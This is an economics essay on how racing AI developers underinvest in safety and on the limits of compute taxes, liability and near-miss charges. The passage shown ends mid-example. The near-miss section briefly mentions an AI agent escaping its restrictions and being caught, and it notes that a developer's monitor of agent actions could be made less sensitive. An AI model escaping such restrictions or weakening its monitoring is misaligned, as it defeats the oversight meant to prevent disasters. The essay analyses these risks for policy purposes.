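# Unobservable safety effort and the limits of input taxes on AI developers

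## Why racing developers take too much risk, and what a corrective tax would do

An input tax on AI developers is a charge on something they use to build their systems, chiefly computing power. Economists have taken an interest in such taxes because a few companies are competing to build more powerful AI first, which gives each of them a reason to hurry at other people's risk. Governments already tax tobacco and carbon emissions, partly because of the damage they do. Taxing AI for the same reason is harder because the damage is a disaster that has not happened, and outsiders cannot easily measure the careful work inside the companies that would make it less likely.

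A developer's main resource is compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. It can use compute to serve paying customers, for capability work, which makes models more powerful or finishes them sooner, or for safety effort, the work that actually lowers the chance of a disaster. Compute used for one of these is unavailable for the others. The company that first builds a much more powerful system stands to win commercial leadership, while a disaster, such as losing control of an AI system or a terrorist using one to make a biological weapon, would hurt everybody, including careful companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the competitors, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks of AI more acute.

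### Models of the race

Formal models of this problem go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. The winner gets 1 if it succeeds, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. A team that sees a rival succeed gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

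If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each of n teams wins with probability 1/n. A team that slightly reduces its safety level, s, improves its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. However, it also slightly raises the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss at a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance is 80 percent.

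Teams in this model skimp on safety only to win. At zero enmity every team chooses complete safety, so the model cannot show how much risk would remain if the prize did not depend on speed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Here too, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them toward speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though each expects a net loss from the race. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would reach a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

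Racing is not inevitable, though. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment and can see each other's progress, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the danger from running ahead of safety is low, the firms race. In a middle range, either racing or mutual restraint can be an equilibrium. If the danger is high enough, the firms hold back to protect their own future profits. Hidden progress makes that restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that teams with better information about one another usually run more risk. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close gives them a reason to cut corners, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's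 moves. How much a government needs to correct therefore depends on how dangerous the race is and on what the racers can see, and the models differ on both.

### Externalities and the first-best tax

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on third parties without compensating them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces the case for taxing such costs to the economist Arthur Pigou, who used factory smoke as an example in 1920. A Pigouvian, or first-best, tax is a charge on the harm itself, set at the marginal harm, which is the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer finishing a month sooner adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost other people $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the tax on that month is also $10 billion.

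The developer may still hurry, but only if the month is worth more to it than $10 billion. The method is attractive because the government does not need to know what the month is worth to the developer, though it does need to know the harm. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI because private companies take the gains while society and future generations bear the risk. They also regard the probability and size of such harm as inherently speculative, which is a serious problem for a tax whose rate ought to equal the harm.

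A tax can only reduce risk if the risk responds to what developers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train their models and whether they will hold them back, and he rejects the idea that the odds are fixed. The tax would also have to fall on the risk in advance, because a disaster large enough to matter could leave nobody to pay afterwards and perhaps nobody to collect.

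### The hazard externality and the contest

Racing causes harm in two ways. The first is the hazard externality, the added disaster risk that a developer's choices impose on others and that the developer does not take into account. The second is the contest for a fixed prize, in which improving one developer's odds of winning worsens the others'. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates and quantifies these two effects.

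Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three developers during a "takeoff period" that starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer picks a fixed share of its compute for capability work. Safety effort stays at 5 percent of compute, and customers get the rest. Each month has a hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, and the monthly hazards add up over the period. A total hazard of 0.12 means roughly an 11 percent chance of disaster, and a total of 1.39 means 75 percent.

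Slowing down changes total hazard in two opposite ways. Safety knowledge keeps growing during a delay, so people understand the dangers better when each further level of capability arrives. In Gan's calibration, a month of learning cuts the hazard still to come by about 8 percent. But a delay also means another month of living with models that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month. When developers put half their compute into capability work, a month of learning lowers total hazard by 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by 0.026, so the value of a month is 0.083 after rounding, or 8.3 percent. The value shrinks as developers slow down. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) identify another benefit of waiting, which Gan leaves out. Scaling up is hard to reverse, so there is less to regret if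 bad news about a technology arrives while its scale is still small.

A developer that accepts a month's delay loses in two ways. It receives its eventual payoff a month later, which at a discount rate of 3 percent a year lowers the payoff's present value by 0.25 percent (r). It also falls behind its rivals. Gan assumes that each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against any one rival by the same factor. The strength of this effect, κ, is 0.075 in the calibration, so a full year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. If three developers are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, and a month's lag lowers that chance by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize makes up half of the industry's final value (the share π is 0.5), so the lag lowers the developer's expected payoff by 2.5 percent, or κ(N−1)π/N, where N is the number of developers. Together,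 the two losses come to 2.75 percent of the expected payoff.

Against this the developer sets the benefit in safety, and here the hazard externality enters. Its own models carry only a third of the industry's hazard, so its delay removes a third of the value of a month. All three developers enjoy that reduction, because a disaster from any of them would wipe out the stakes of all. The developer counts only what it gains itself. It will therefore accept the delay only if a third of the value of a month is at least 2.75 percent, which is to say if the value of a month is at least three times that. Multiplying through by N gives Gan's hurdle:

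Nr + κ(N−1)π

With three developers it comes to 8.25 percent a month, which Gan rounds to 8.3. Ordinary discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, the hazard externality for 0.50 and the contest for 7.5.

A common rule sets the same pace for every developer. If everybody waits a month, nobody's odds of winning change, and each developer gets the whole reduction in hazard. Discounting is the only remaining reason not to wait, so the hurdle falls to 0.25 percent, one thirty-third of what it was without the rule. One conscientious developer cannot match the effect of a common rule by slowing down alone. When Gan holds a single developer to the slow pace that a common rule would choose, its rivals cut their capability work only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve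 if it bound all three developers.

### How much of the risk comes from the contest

The contest supplies most of the hurdle, but its share of the actual danger is harder to state. Gan computes what the developers would do with each part of the race externality taken away:

| | Compute for capability work | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 75% |
| Without the contest | 0.33% | 12% |
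| Without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 33% |
| Without either (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing adds 69 percentage points to the chance of disaster. The share due to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of those points, or 91 percent. If each developer is first made to count the full hazard its own work adds, the chance of disaster falls to 33 percent, and the contest then accounts for 39 percent of the 69 points. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A developer that counts a third of the damage gives three times the weight to every private reason for speed, and the contest is the biggest of those reasons. The 7.5 in the hurdle is therefore 2.5 multiplied by three.

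The answer also depends on how dangerous the race is. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of disaster at full speed. The contest then accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is counted first and 20 percent if it is counted second. Averaged over the two orders, its share is 44 percent in this case and 65 percent in the earlier, more dangerous one. The claim that the contest causes nine tenths of the risk is therefore doubtful, while the conclusion that neither part can safely be ignored holds up much better.

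These calculations describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent and the three companies come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals. The group offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. Gan then assumed that racing developers would put half of their compute into capability work, and chose κ to produce that result. The 7.5 is therefore the remainder that the contest would have to contribute for such a fast race to make sense, given that a month is worth 8.3 percent and the other motives add up to 0.75. Gan did not use market data on the value of a head start to calculate it.

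If the chance of disaster at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough by themselves to drive developers past the assumed pace, leaving nothing for the contest to explain. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so the right figure for the model is probably higher, but not clearly above 12 percent.

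A further limit, which matters more for taxation, is that Gan's benchmark, the common rule, maximises the developers' joint payoff rather than the welfare of society. It leaves out the deaths and losses that a disaster would bring to everyone else, and the benefits that customers and patients would miss while they waited for better AI. Counting the losses would favour a slower pace than the common rule, and counting the delayed benefits would favour a faster one. Fudenberg and Koh, in whose model firms also care only about their own profits, note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took some account of the harm to society. The hazard externality in a real first-best tax would have to cover the public as well as rival developers, so its size would differ.

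### What a fully informed government would charge

A government that knew everything in the model would need two charges. The first, on unsafe development, would equal the expected harm that a developer's choices add for everyone else. A developer could reduce it by going slower or by putting more into safety effort, whichever was cheaper. The second, on speed, would equal the chance of winning that a developer takes from its rivals by arriving sooner. Safety effort would not reduce this charge, because even a very careful developer lowers its rivals' chances by arriving early.

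A charge on unsafe development that only made each developer count the damage to its rivals would result in a 33 percent chance of disaster in Gan's race (third row of the table). Adding the public's losses would lower that chance further. Each developer would still gain privately from overtaking a competitor, and so would go faster than the hazard alone would justify. A charge on speed alone would leave developers ignoring most of the damage they do.

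Profit sharing can also weaken the contest. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues: every firm commits to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. In the version where all teams know one another's capabilities, a leader who is 0.3 ahead under maximum enmity chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the firms have pledged half the prize to causes that all of them value as highly as their own profits, the safety level doubles and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. The effect is similar in Gan's model, where halving the prize's share of industry value, with κ unchanged, lowers the chance of disaster from 75 to 49 percent. A tax on the winner's profits could weaken the contest in the same way, but it would leave the hazard externality in place.

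Koh and Sanguanmoo prefer to limit speed directly. In their model, a regulator faces a firm that may know more than the regulator and may not fully count the harm to society. The best guarantee against the worst case is a cap on how fast the firm can scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. This is a serious alternative to a tax, and Faivre and Cen acknowledge that a firm may treat a tax as a fee and carry on, a weakness the cap avoids. A tax has the advantage of leaving room for a developer who can go quickly and safely, but only if the government can tell such a developer from one that is fast but unsafe.

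The charge on unsafe development depends on how much a company's conduct changes the odds of disaster, and therefore on its actual safety effort. The charge on speed depends on how far the company's capability work has advanced, including in unreleased models. Whether a regulator can set these charges accurately depends on whether it can observe both safety effort and capability progress.

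## Why regulators cannot see safety effort

A regulator can find out roughly how many chips a large AI developer uses, but it is much harder to tell whether the people using them have made a disaster less likely. Economists use the term hidden action for a choice that the regulator cannot observe, and so cannot reward or charge for directly. Similarly, a driver whose insurance covers every accident has less reason to take care, and the insurer cannot see how carefully they drive. Economists call the temptation to take less care moral hazard.

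An insurer also cannot tell which of its customers have poor eyesight. Eyesight is a hidden type, a fact about the person rather than an action like speeding. An AI developer's type includes its researchers' ability, its leaders' concern for the public and how dangerous they believe their work to be. Insurers can infer a hidden type by offering a choice of policies, since high-risk customers tend to pick fuller cover. To discourage carelessness, they need some evidence of conduct, such as an accident record. Even a regulator that knew a developer's type would not know its actions, since a company whose leaders fear a disaster may still neglect safety when a rival is about to overtake it.

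### When developers and regulators disagree about the danger

A tax on harm can fail even if every action is visible, when the developer has a trait that others cannot observe (a hidden type). *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models one developer over two periods. In the first period, the developer can sell its product to everybody or run a beta test on a limited group, which may reveal how harmful the product is. In the second, it either releases the product widely or withdraws it. The developer is more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm to third parties, and nobody else can observe how optimistic it is.

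The first-best tax charges the developer for whatever harm occurs. It works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. If the developer thinks the risk is lower, it expects to pay less than the regulator expects to collect. For example, suppose a release is worth $30 billion to its developer and might cause a $10 trillion disaster. The regulator puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100, so it expects $100 billion of harm and the release should not go ahead. The developer puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, expects to pay $10 billion and releases the product. The tax has no effect on a developer that sees no danger, because that developer expects to pay nothing.

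The regulator could instead charge in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. This works in the second period of the model, because a tax that takes all the revenue from a harmful product stops every developer, whatever it believes. The advance tax fails in the first period, when some testing is worthwhile and the amount a developer chooses at a given tax rate depends on what it expects to learn. An optimistic developer expects good news followed by large sales, so it tests on more people than the regulator would like. To correct this, the regulator would have to fit the tax to each developer's beliefs. If asked, developers will claim to be more worried than they are, because worried developers pay less.

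Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should cap the size of the test and then use the results to decide whether to allow release. The cap works even if the regulator doesn't know developers' beliefs, because every developer who wants a larger test stops at the same point. They also show that a tax confiscating the revenue of any developer who departs from the right quantity would work equally well, but that an ordinary tax with a constant rate per unit sold would fail.

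The result depends on treating society's estimate of the risk as correct. Where developers know much more than regulators and the two broadly agree, Guerreiro and colleagues expect a charge on realised harm to work well. Unlike a real regulator, the one in their model can count the users and faces no hidden safety effort by the developer, so the only thing it cannot observe is the developer's beliefs.

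A company's own statements reveal little about its type, partly because it speaks to several audiences. Investors may prefer to hear that safety is cheap, while regulators and worried employees may prefer to hear the opposite. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the company's president, describes significant progress on its mission and adds that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the share documents, Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, judged that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay real costs for safety.

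### Four meanings of investing in safety

A company's investment in safety can mean money, compute, effort or results, and these can differ widely. Money labelled safety is whatever the company books under that heading, such as salaries and fees for outside testers. Compute labelled safety is the chip time the company assigns to projects with that label. Safety effort is the work that lowers the chance of a disaster, whatever it is called. Achieved safety is how low that chance ends up, and it depends partly on luck, because models built one way may turn out to be easier to control than models built another way.

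One of the few published figures is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports the company's caution that this share does not represent all of its safety work, because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model. Ten good researchers studying why a model deceives its users may need few chips, and an expensive project may find nothing.

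How far compute can stray from results is clear from Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion to Gan's study of the race. Here Gan considers one developer that starts from the same split of compute as the racers did. One rule raises the safety share from 5 to 14.5 percent and takes the extra compute from customers. Gan then varies how much each unit of safety research achieves:

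| Productivity of safety research | Chance of disaster with 5% of compute on safety | Chance of disaster with 14.5% of compute on safety |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the assumed level | 98% | 97% |
| Half the assumed level | 94% | 88% |
| The assumed level | 75% | 58% |
| One and a half times the assumed level | 51% | 31% |

A regulator that counts chips can see what share of its compute a developer uses for safety, but not how productive its researchers are. In the worked scenario behind Gan's earlier figures, a developer with productive researchers and 5 percent of its compute in safety is safer than one with weak researchers and nearly three times that share. Like those figures, these percentages are not estimates, but the ordering should hold under other assumptions as long as research quality varies this widely.

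### What outsiders can observe today

Chips are the easiest thing to see, because frontier developers need so many that the purchases, buildings and electricity demand are hard to hide. Gan cites work by other researchers showing that outsiders can detect and count compute, that chip monitoring can verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one to answer questions, which is called inference. A regulator could therefore learn a good deal about how a developer divides its compute between training and inference.

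Company accounts also show spending on compute. Mowshowitz estimates from the share documents that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute. Gan reports from the same documents that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Because prices change, this fourfold rise in spending doesn't necessarily mean four times as many chips.

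Regulators cannot reliably tell safety research from capability work, because the two can look the same from outside and may even be the same project. Training models on human ratings of their answers began largely as safety research, and it also helped turn language models into products that people would pay for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every workload, recording the user, chip type, hours, model and data. Somebody must still decide which research counts as capability work, and Dean and Larsen devote a separate supplement to drawing that line. They also think that companies under pressure could defeat a basic version of the log, so the quality of audits matters.

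Gan tries to measure how much a regulator's ignorance raises the chance of disaster. The regulator must commit to fixed compute shares before learning which of 13 possible versions of safety research is true. In the versions where safety research does nothing for capability, the best fixed shares bring the chance of disaster within 0.28 percentage points of what an informed regulator could achieve. Where safety research also speeds up capability, the gap reaches 5.9 points on the smallest of the three budgets Gan tests. The regulator could close the whole gap by learning whether this spillover exists, but none of it by learning whether safety research is weak. So a regulator choosing how to divide compute mainly needs to know whether safety projects also advance capability. Even then, it could not say how safe the result was, since that depends on which version is true.

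Progress on capability is also partly hidden, and a charge on speed would depend on measuring it. Anyone can test a released model, but outsiders rely on what a company chooses to publish about its internal work. In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, introducing it with the remark that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". According to IT之家, the main result is that Claude, Anthropic's AI, led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 internal tasks, had Claude investigate how they were done and had a separate Claude model grade how automated they were. It plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, but for now the 26 percent figure comes only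 from the company.

### The fungible pool

These accounts come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the United States Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. The filing is better evidence than a blog post because investors can sue over false statements in it, but it is still the company's own account. The cover carries the usual notice that no regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate.

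Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which the company allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. The same chip can answer a customer's question in the morning and train a model in the afternoon. Anthropic also says it plans and assesses this compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". If so, secrecy is only part of the regulator's difficulty, because some of the records it would want do not exist until someone sorts the workloads. Anthropic did this for one week in July, and Gan notes that even then the company relied on best-effort labels.

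The accounts do imply that compute for paying customers made up at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. Gan notes that the rest, at least 73 percent in the later period, covers internal use and people who use the product for free as well as research and model development. It also includes safety work. If research took the entire 73 percent, the July estimate of 6 percent would put safety research at a little over 4 percent of the company's compute.

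The vagueness matters for policy. Gan finds that whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability work depends on whether capability work takes more than 64 percent of compute. Above that level, it should come from capability work, whatever customers could do with the freed chips, because capability work already has so much compute that losing a point causes less delay. Below it, customers may be the better source. Anthropic's 73 percent looks safely above the threshold, but if free users and internal use account for nine points of that, capability work's share falls to 64 percent. Gan accepts that the true share could be lower. A regulator with the full accounts could still be unsure which side of the threshold the company is on.

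### OpenAI's 20 percent

A promise about safety compute is as hard to check as a measurement of it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged it 20 percent of the compute the company had secured to date, over four years. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing six people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote publicly that it had at times been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team.

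Whether OpenAI broke its promise is less clear than those reports suggest. It had not said whether the 20 percent would come evenly over the four years or mostly at the end, and the four years do not end until July 2027. It had also tied the amount to the compute it held in 2023. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20 percent of the first year's amount is 1.25 percent of the amount four years later, so a company could keep such a promise in full while its safety share shrank. It could also choose what counted as work on the problem. Outsiders learned about the shortage of chips because people left and talked, and a regulator could not rely on that to administer a tax.

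Proposals to require a minimum share of AI research budgets for safety have the same weakness. Gan mentions a 2024 article in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for at least a third of those budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed with the White House in September 2026 avoids this problem by setting no amount. It commits the companies to monitor their models, with internal teams, independent auditors and a board committee to oversee the results.

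### Charging for outcomes instead

An obvious reply is that the regulator need not watch the work if it can charge for the results. Employers do this when they pay a salesman on commission. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) is the classic account of when it works. An outcome is worth including in a contract if it carries information about the hidden action beyond what the other available measures already provide. How strongly pay should respond depends on how much likelier the outcome is under careful conduct than under careless conduct. With two possible levels of effort, the best contract satisfies

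1/u′(w) = λ + μ(1 − f_careless/f_careful)

Here w is the pay after a given outcome, and u′ is the value to the recipient of one more dollar. The two f terms are the probabilities of that outcome under careless and careful conduct. λ and μ are positive and the same for every outcome. Since an extra dollar is worth less to someone who has more, pay rises with the bracketed term.

Suppose that safety effort cuts the yearly risk of disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. A careful developer then has a 90.4 percent chance of going ten years without a disaster (0.99 to the tenth power), and a careless one has an 81.7 percent chance. Ten years without a disaster therefore raise the odds that a developer is careful by a factor of only 1.11. A regulator that started at even odds would now put the chance that the developer is careful at about 53 percent. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take almost 300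 years without a disaster.

The bracket in the formula is only 0.10 after a quiet decade but −0.91 after a decade with a disaster. The reward for good behaviour is very small, so nearly all of the incentive has to come from the punishment after a disaster.

A firm under strict liability pays for all the harm it causes, whether or not anyone can prove that it was careless, so the regulator does not need to observe its safety effort. If careful conduct lowers the yearly risk of a disaster by one percentage point, and the disaster would cost others $10 trillion, then careful conduct reduces expected harm by $100 billion a year. A developer that would really have to pay for the harm would spend up to that amount on safety.

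No developer could pay the full damages. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which would cover about 1.3 percent of them. If that is all a court could collect, halving the yearly risk saves the developer $1.3 billion a year in expected damages, and liability gives it no reason to spend more than that on an effort worth $100 billion to everyone else. The developer may also take care because it could lose its own future in the disaster, but liability does not add to that incentive. Victims might also have to share the remaining money with compute suppliers the company owes. Guerreiro and colleagues include a milder version of this limit in their model by capping the tax at the period's sales revenue. A charge on realised harm then fails even when developer and regulator agree about the risk, while their cap on testing and release still works. Compulsory insurance could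 increase the money available for damages, though they also note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies.

Liability also requires someone to establish which developer caused the harm, which may be impossible if several companies' models were involved. Kathleen Segerson's *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1988) addresses the same problem for water pollution. When fertiliser runs off many farms into one lake, an inspector can measure the total pollution but cannot trace it to a farm. Segerson proposes charging every farm according to the total. If an extra ton does $1 million of damage, each farm pays $1 million for every ton above a target and receives $1 million for every ton below it. Each farm then bears the full marginal harm of its own runoff, even though nobody has measured it.

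If three farms split the charge for the damage, each would count only a third of the damage it causes, as Gan's three developers do with their shared hazard. Charging each farm for the full damage corrects this. It also collects three times the damage for every ton above the target, but if the target is well chosen, the farms owe nothing on average.

Under a group charge, each of three AI developers would owe the full $10 trillion if any of them caused a disaster, so nobody would need to identify which one was responsible. But the charges would total $30 trillion, and each company could still pay no more than before. Segerson's regulator can also sample the lake every month, whereas an AI regulator cannot measure the risk of a disaster and can only observe a disaster once it happens. A developer that expected a disaster to leave nobody to collect the money would ignore either kind of charge.

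### Near-misses

Regulators could instead charge developers for near-misses, such as when an AI agent escapes its restrictions but is caught in time. These happen often enough to be informative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one near-miss in a thousand becomes a disaster, and that a careless developer has 20 a year and a careful one has 10. The yearly risks of disaster are then 2 and 1 percent, as before. If near-misses arrive at random, a year with exactly 10 of them is about 21 times as likely for the careful developer as for the careless one. That year would be stronger evidence of care than two centuries without a disaster.

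The payments are also more manageable. Each near-miss carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of $10 trillion in harm, so the charge is $10 billion. The regulator could borrow Segerson's target, charging only for near-misses above ten a year and paying a rebate for each one below ten. On average, the careful developer would owe nothing and the careless one would owe $100 billion, which a company with $131 billion in the bank could pay once.

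Developers usually count their own safety incidents. Anthropic has an automatic system that checks its AI agents' actions before they take effect. According to IT之家, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions in August 2026. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 conversation records a week, of which roughly 50 go to a human reviewer. A low count could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor, which the company controls, is lenient. If a regulator charged $10 billion per incident, the cheapest way to reduce the bill would be to make the monitor less sensitive or to check less often. Monitoring is itself safety effort, so the charge would discourage some of the conduct the regulator wanted.

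Aviation regulators in the United States chose the opposite policy for this reason. Pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. To get these reports, the aviation authority gives up some deterrence by generally waiving the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it promptly.

A regulator that charges developers for near-misses could also penalize concealment. Developers would have a financial reason to report a near-miss only if the expected penalty for hiding it exceeded the charge for reporting it. With a $10 billion charge and a one-in-ten chance that outsiders discover a hidden near-miss, the penalty would have to exceed $100 billion per incident, and two or three such penalties would bankrupt almost any developer. Raising the chance of discovery to one half lowers the required penalty to $20 billion. Near-miss charges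 therefore become practical only as outsiders get better at finding incidents themselves.

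## What a uniform compute tax does to safety

Until outsiders can find dangerous incidents themselves, a government that wants to tax AI developers has to tax something it can already count, and chips are the obvious candidate. A uniform compute tax is an input tax that charges the same rate per unit of compute, whatever the developer uses it for. The tax office doesn't have to decide which projects count as safety, and developers gain nothing by relabelling capability work as safety work. But safety effort also uses compute, and the tax raises the price of compute equally for both kinds of work. A tax meant to reduce the risk of a disaster therefore also discourages safety effort, which reduces that risk.

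### A race with one price for compute

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models which effect is larger. Developers in the model buy compute at a single price, r, and divide it between capability work (X_p) and safety effort (X_s). A tax is a rise in r. How developers label their compute doesn't matter in the model, because every unit in X_s does real safety work.

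Capability, p, grows with the compute behind it:

p = B·X_p^β

B measures how productive the developer is, and β is the percentage gain in capability from 1 percent more compute. At β = 0.5, four times the compute doubles capability. Jensen and colleagues chose this form because neural network performance tends to follow such a curve. They assume that safety research does too, though the evidence for that is much thinner.

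Safety takes the form of odds:

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means four to one, or 80 percent. A and α play the same role for safety as B and β do for capability. The last factor lowers the odds as capability grows, and θ (theta) sets how much. At θ = 1, a developer that doubles its capability without adding safety compute halves s from 4 to 2, and its chance of avoiding a disaster drops from 80 to 67 percent. The chance drops to 74 percent at θ = 0.5 and to 59 percent at θ = 1.5. θ could be negative in a market where only safe products perform well, and Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a possible case.

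Each developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of the total capability in the race. The winner gets a prize worth 1, provided that nobody causes a disaster. If somebody does, nobody gets the prize and each developer bears a private cost, d. In the main version of the model, every developer can cause a disaster independently, so two developers who are each 80 percent safe have a joint chance of 64 percent of avoiding one. Calling that joint chance σ, a developer's expected payoff is

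σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p)

This sum leaves out both the public's losses and the winning chances that a developer takes from its rivals, so both parts of the race externality are present.

### When a higher price makes the race safer

Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a higher compute price raises the joint chance of avoiding a disaster if and only if θ > α/β.

To see why, suppose a tax shrinks both uses of compute in the same proportion. Losing 1 percent of safety compute lowers the safety odds by α percent. Losing 1 percent of capability compute lowers capability by β percent, which raises the safety odds by θβ percent. So the race becomes safer if θβ is larger than α, which is the same condition. For instance, if α and β are both 0.5 and the tax halves both uses, the safety odds rise by 19 percent at θ = 1.5 and fall by 16 percent at θ = 0.5.

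The tax improves safety when doubling both safety effort and capability work would make developers more dangerous, because the tax reduces both in proportion. If doubling both would make developers safer, the tax makes them less safe.

Jensen and colleagues checked the result numerically but did not prove it. They computed the equilibrium, the point at which no developer wants to change its choice, for many combinations of parameters, and the condition held in each. It also held when only the winner of the race could cause a disaster. One sentence in the paper's introduction states the condition backwards, but the equations and numerical results agree on θ > α/β.

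### Why the tax hardly moves the split

Developers do not have to cut both uses of compute equally. Whether the tax shifts the mix toward safety depends on what they gain from each use.

One percent more safety compute raises a developer's safety odds by α percent, which raises the joint chance of avoiding a disaster by α/(1+s) percent. The developer's stake in that chance is q + d, its shot at the prize plus the loss it escapes. It buys safety compute until the extra cost equals the extra gain:

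r·X_s = ασ(q + d)/(1 + s)

One percent more capability compute raises the chance of winning by β·q(1−q) percentage points, but it also lowers the safety odds by θβ percent. The corresponding condition is

r·X_p = βσ[q(1 − q) − θ(q + d)/(1 + s)]

Dividing one condition by the other gives the split:

X_p/X_s = (β/α)[(1 + s)·q(1 − q)/(q + d) − θ]

The price r cancels out because a developer pays the same for a chip whether it trains a stronger model or tests an existing one. A higher price therefore gives it no reason to prefer either use. The tax makes the developer buy less compute in total and can change the split only indirectly, through s. If the race becomes safer, s rises and further safety gains are worth less, so the developer shifts toward capability work, and it shifts toward safety work if the race becomes more dangerous.

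Competition and the private cost of disaster directly affect how developers split compute between capability and safety work. When θ = 0.5, α = β, and each developer is held at 80 percent safe, two competing developers each put 67 percent of this compute into capability work if a disaster costs them only the lost prize. With five developers, the share is 78 percent. With two developers and a disaster that costs each a further half of the prize, it is 43 percent.

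The split formula also explains why the threshold is θ = α/β. At that value, the safety odds depend only on the ratio of X_s to X_p, and under the formula that ratio does not depend on the price. A tax therefore reduces everyone's compute without changing the split or the danger.

### Two developers under a uniform tax

An example with invented figures illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose two identical developers race for a prize worth $1 trillion, with α and β both equal to 0.5 and d equal to zero. (Gan uses the same square-root relation for the speed of capability research.) Compute costs $32 billion a unit, or 0.032 of the prize, and A and B are set so that each developer starts out 80 percent safe. A tax then doubles the price of compute to $64 billion a unit.

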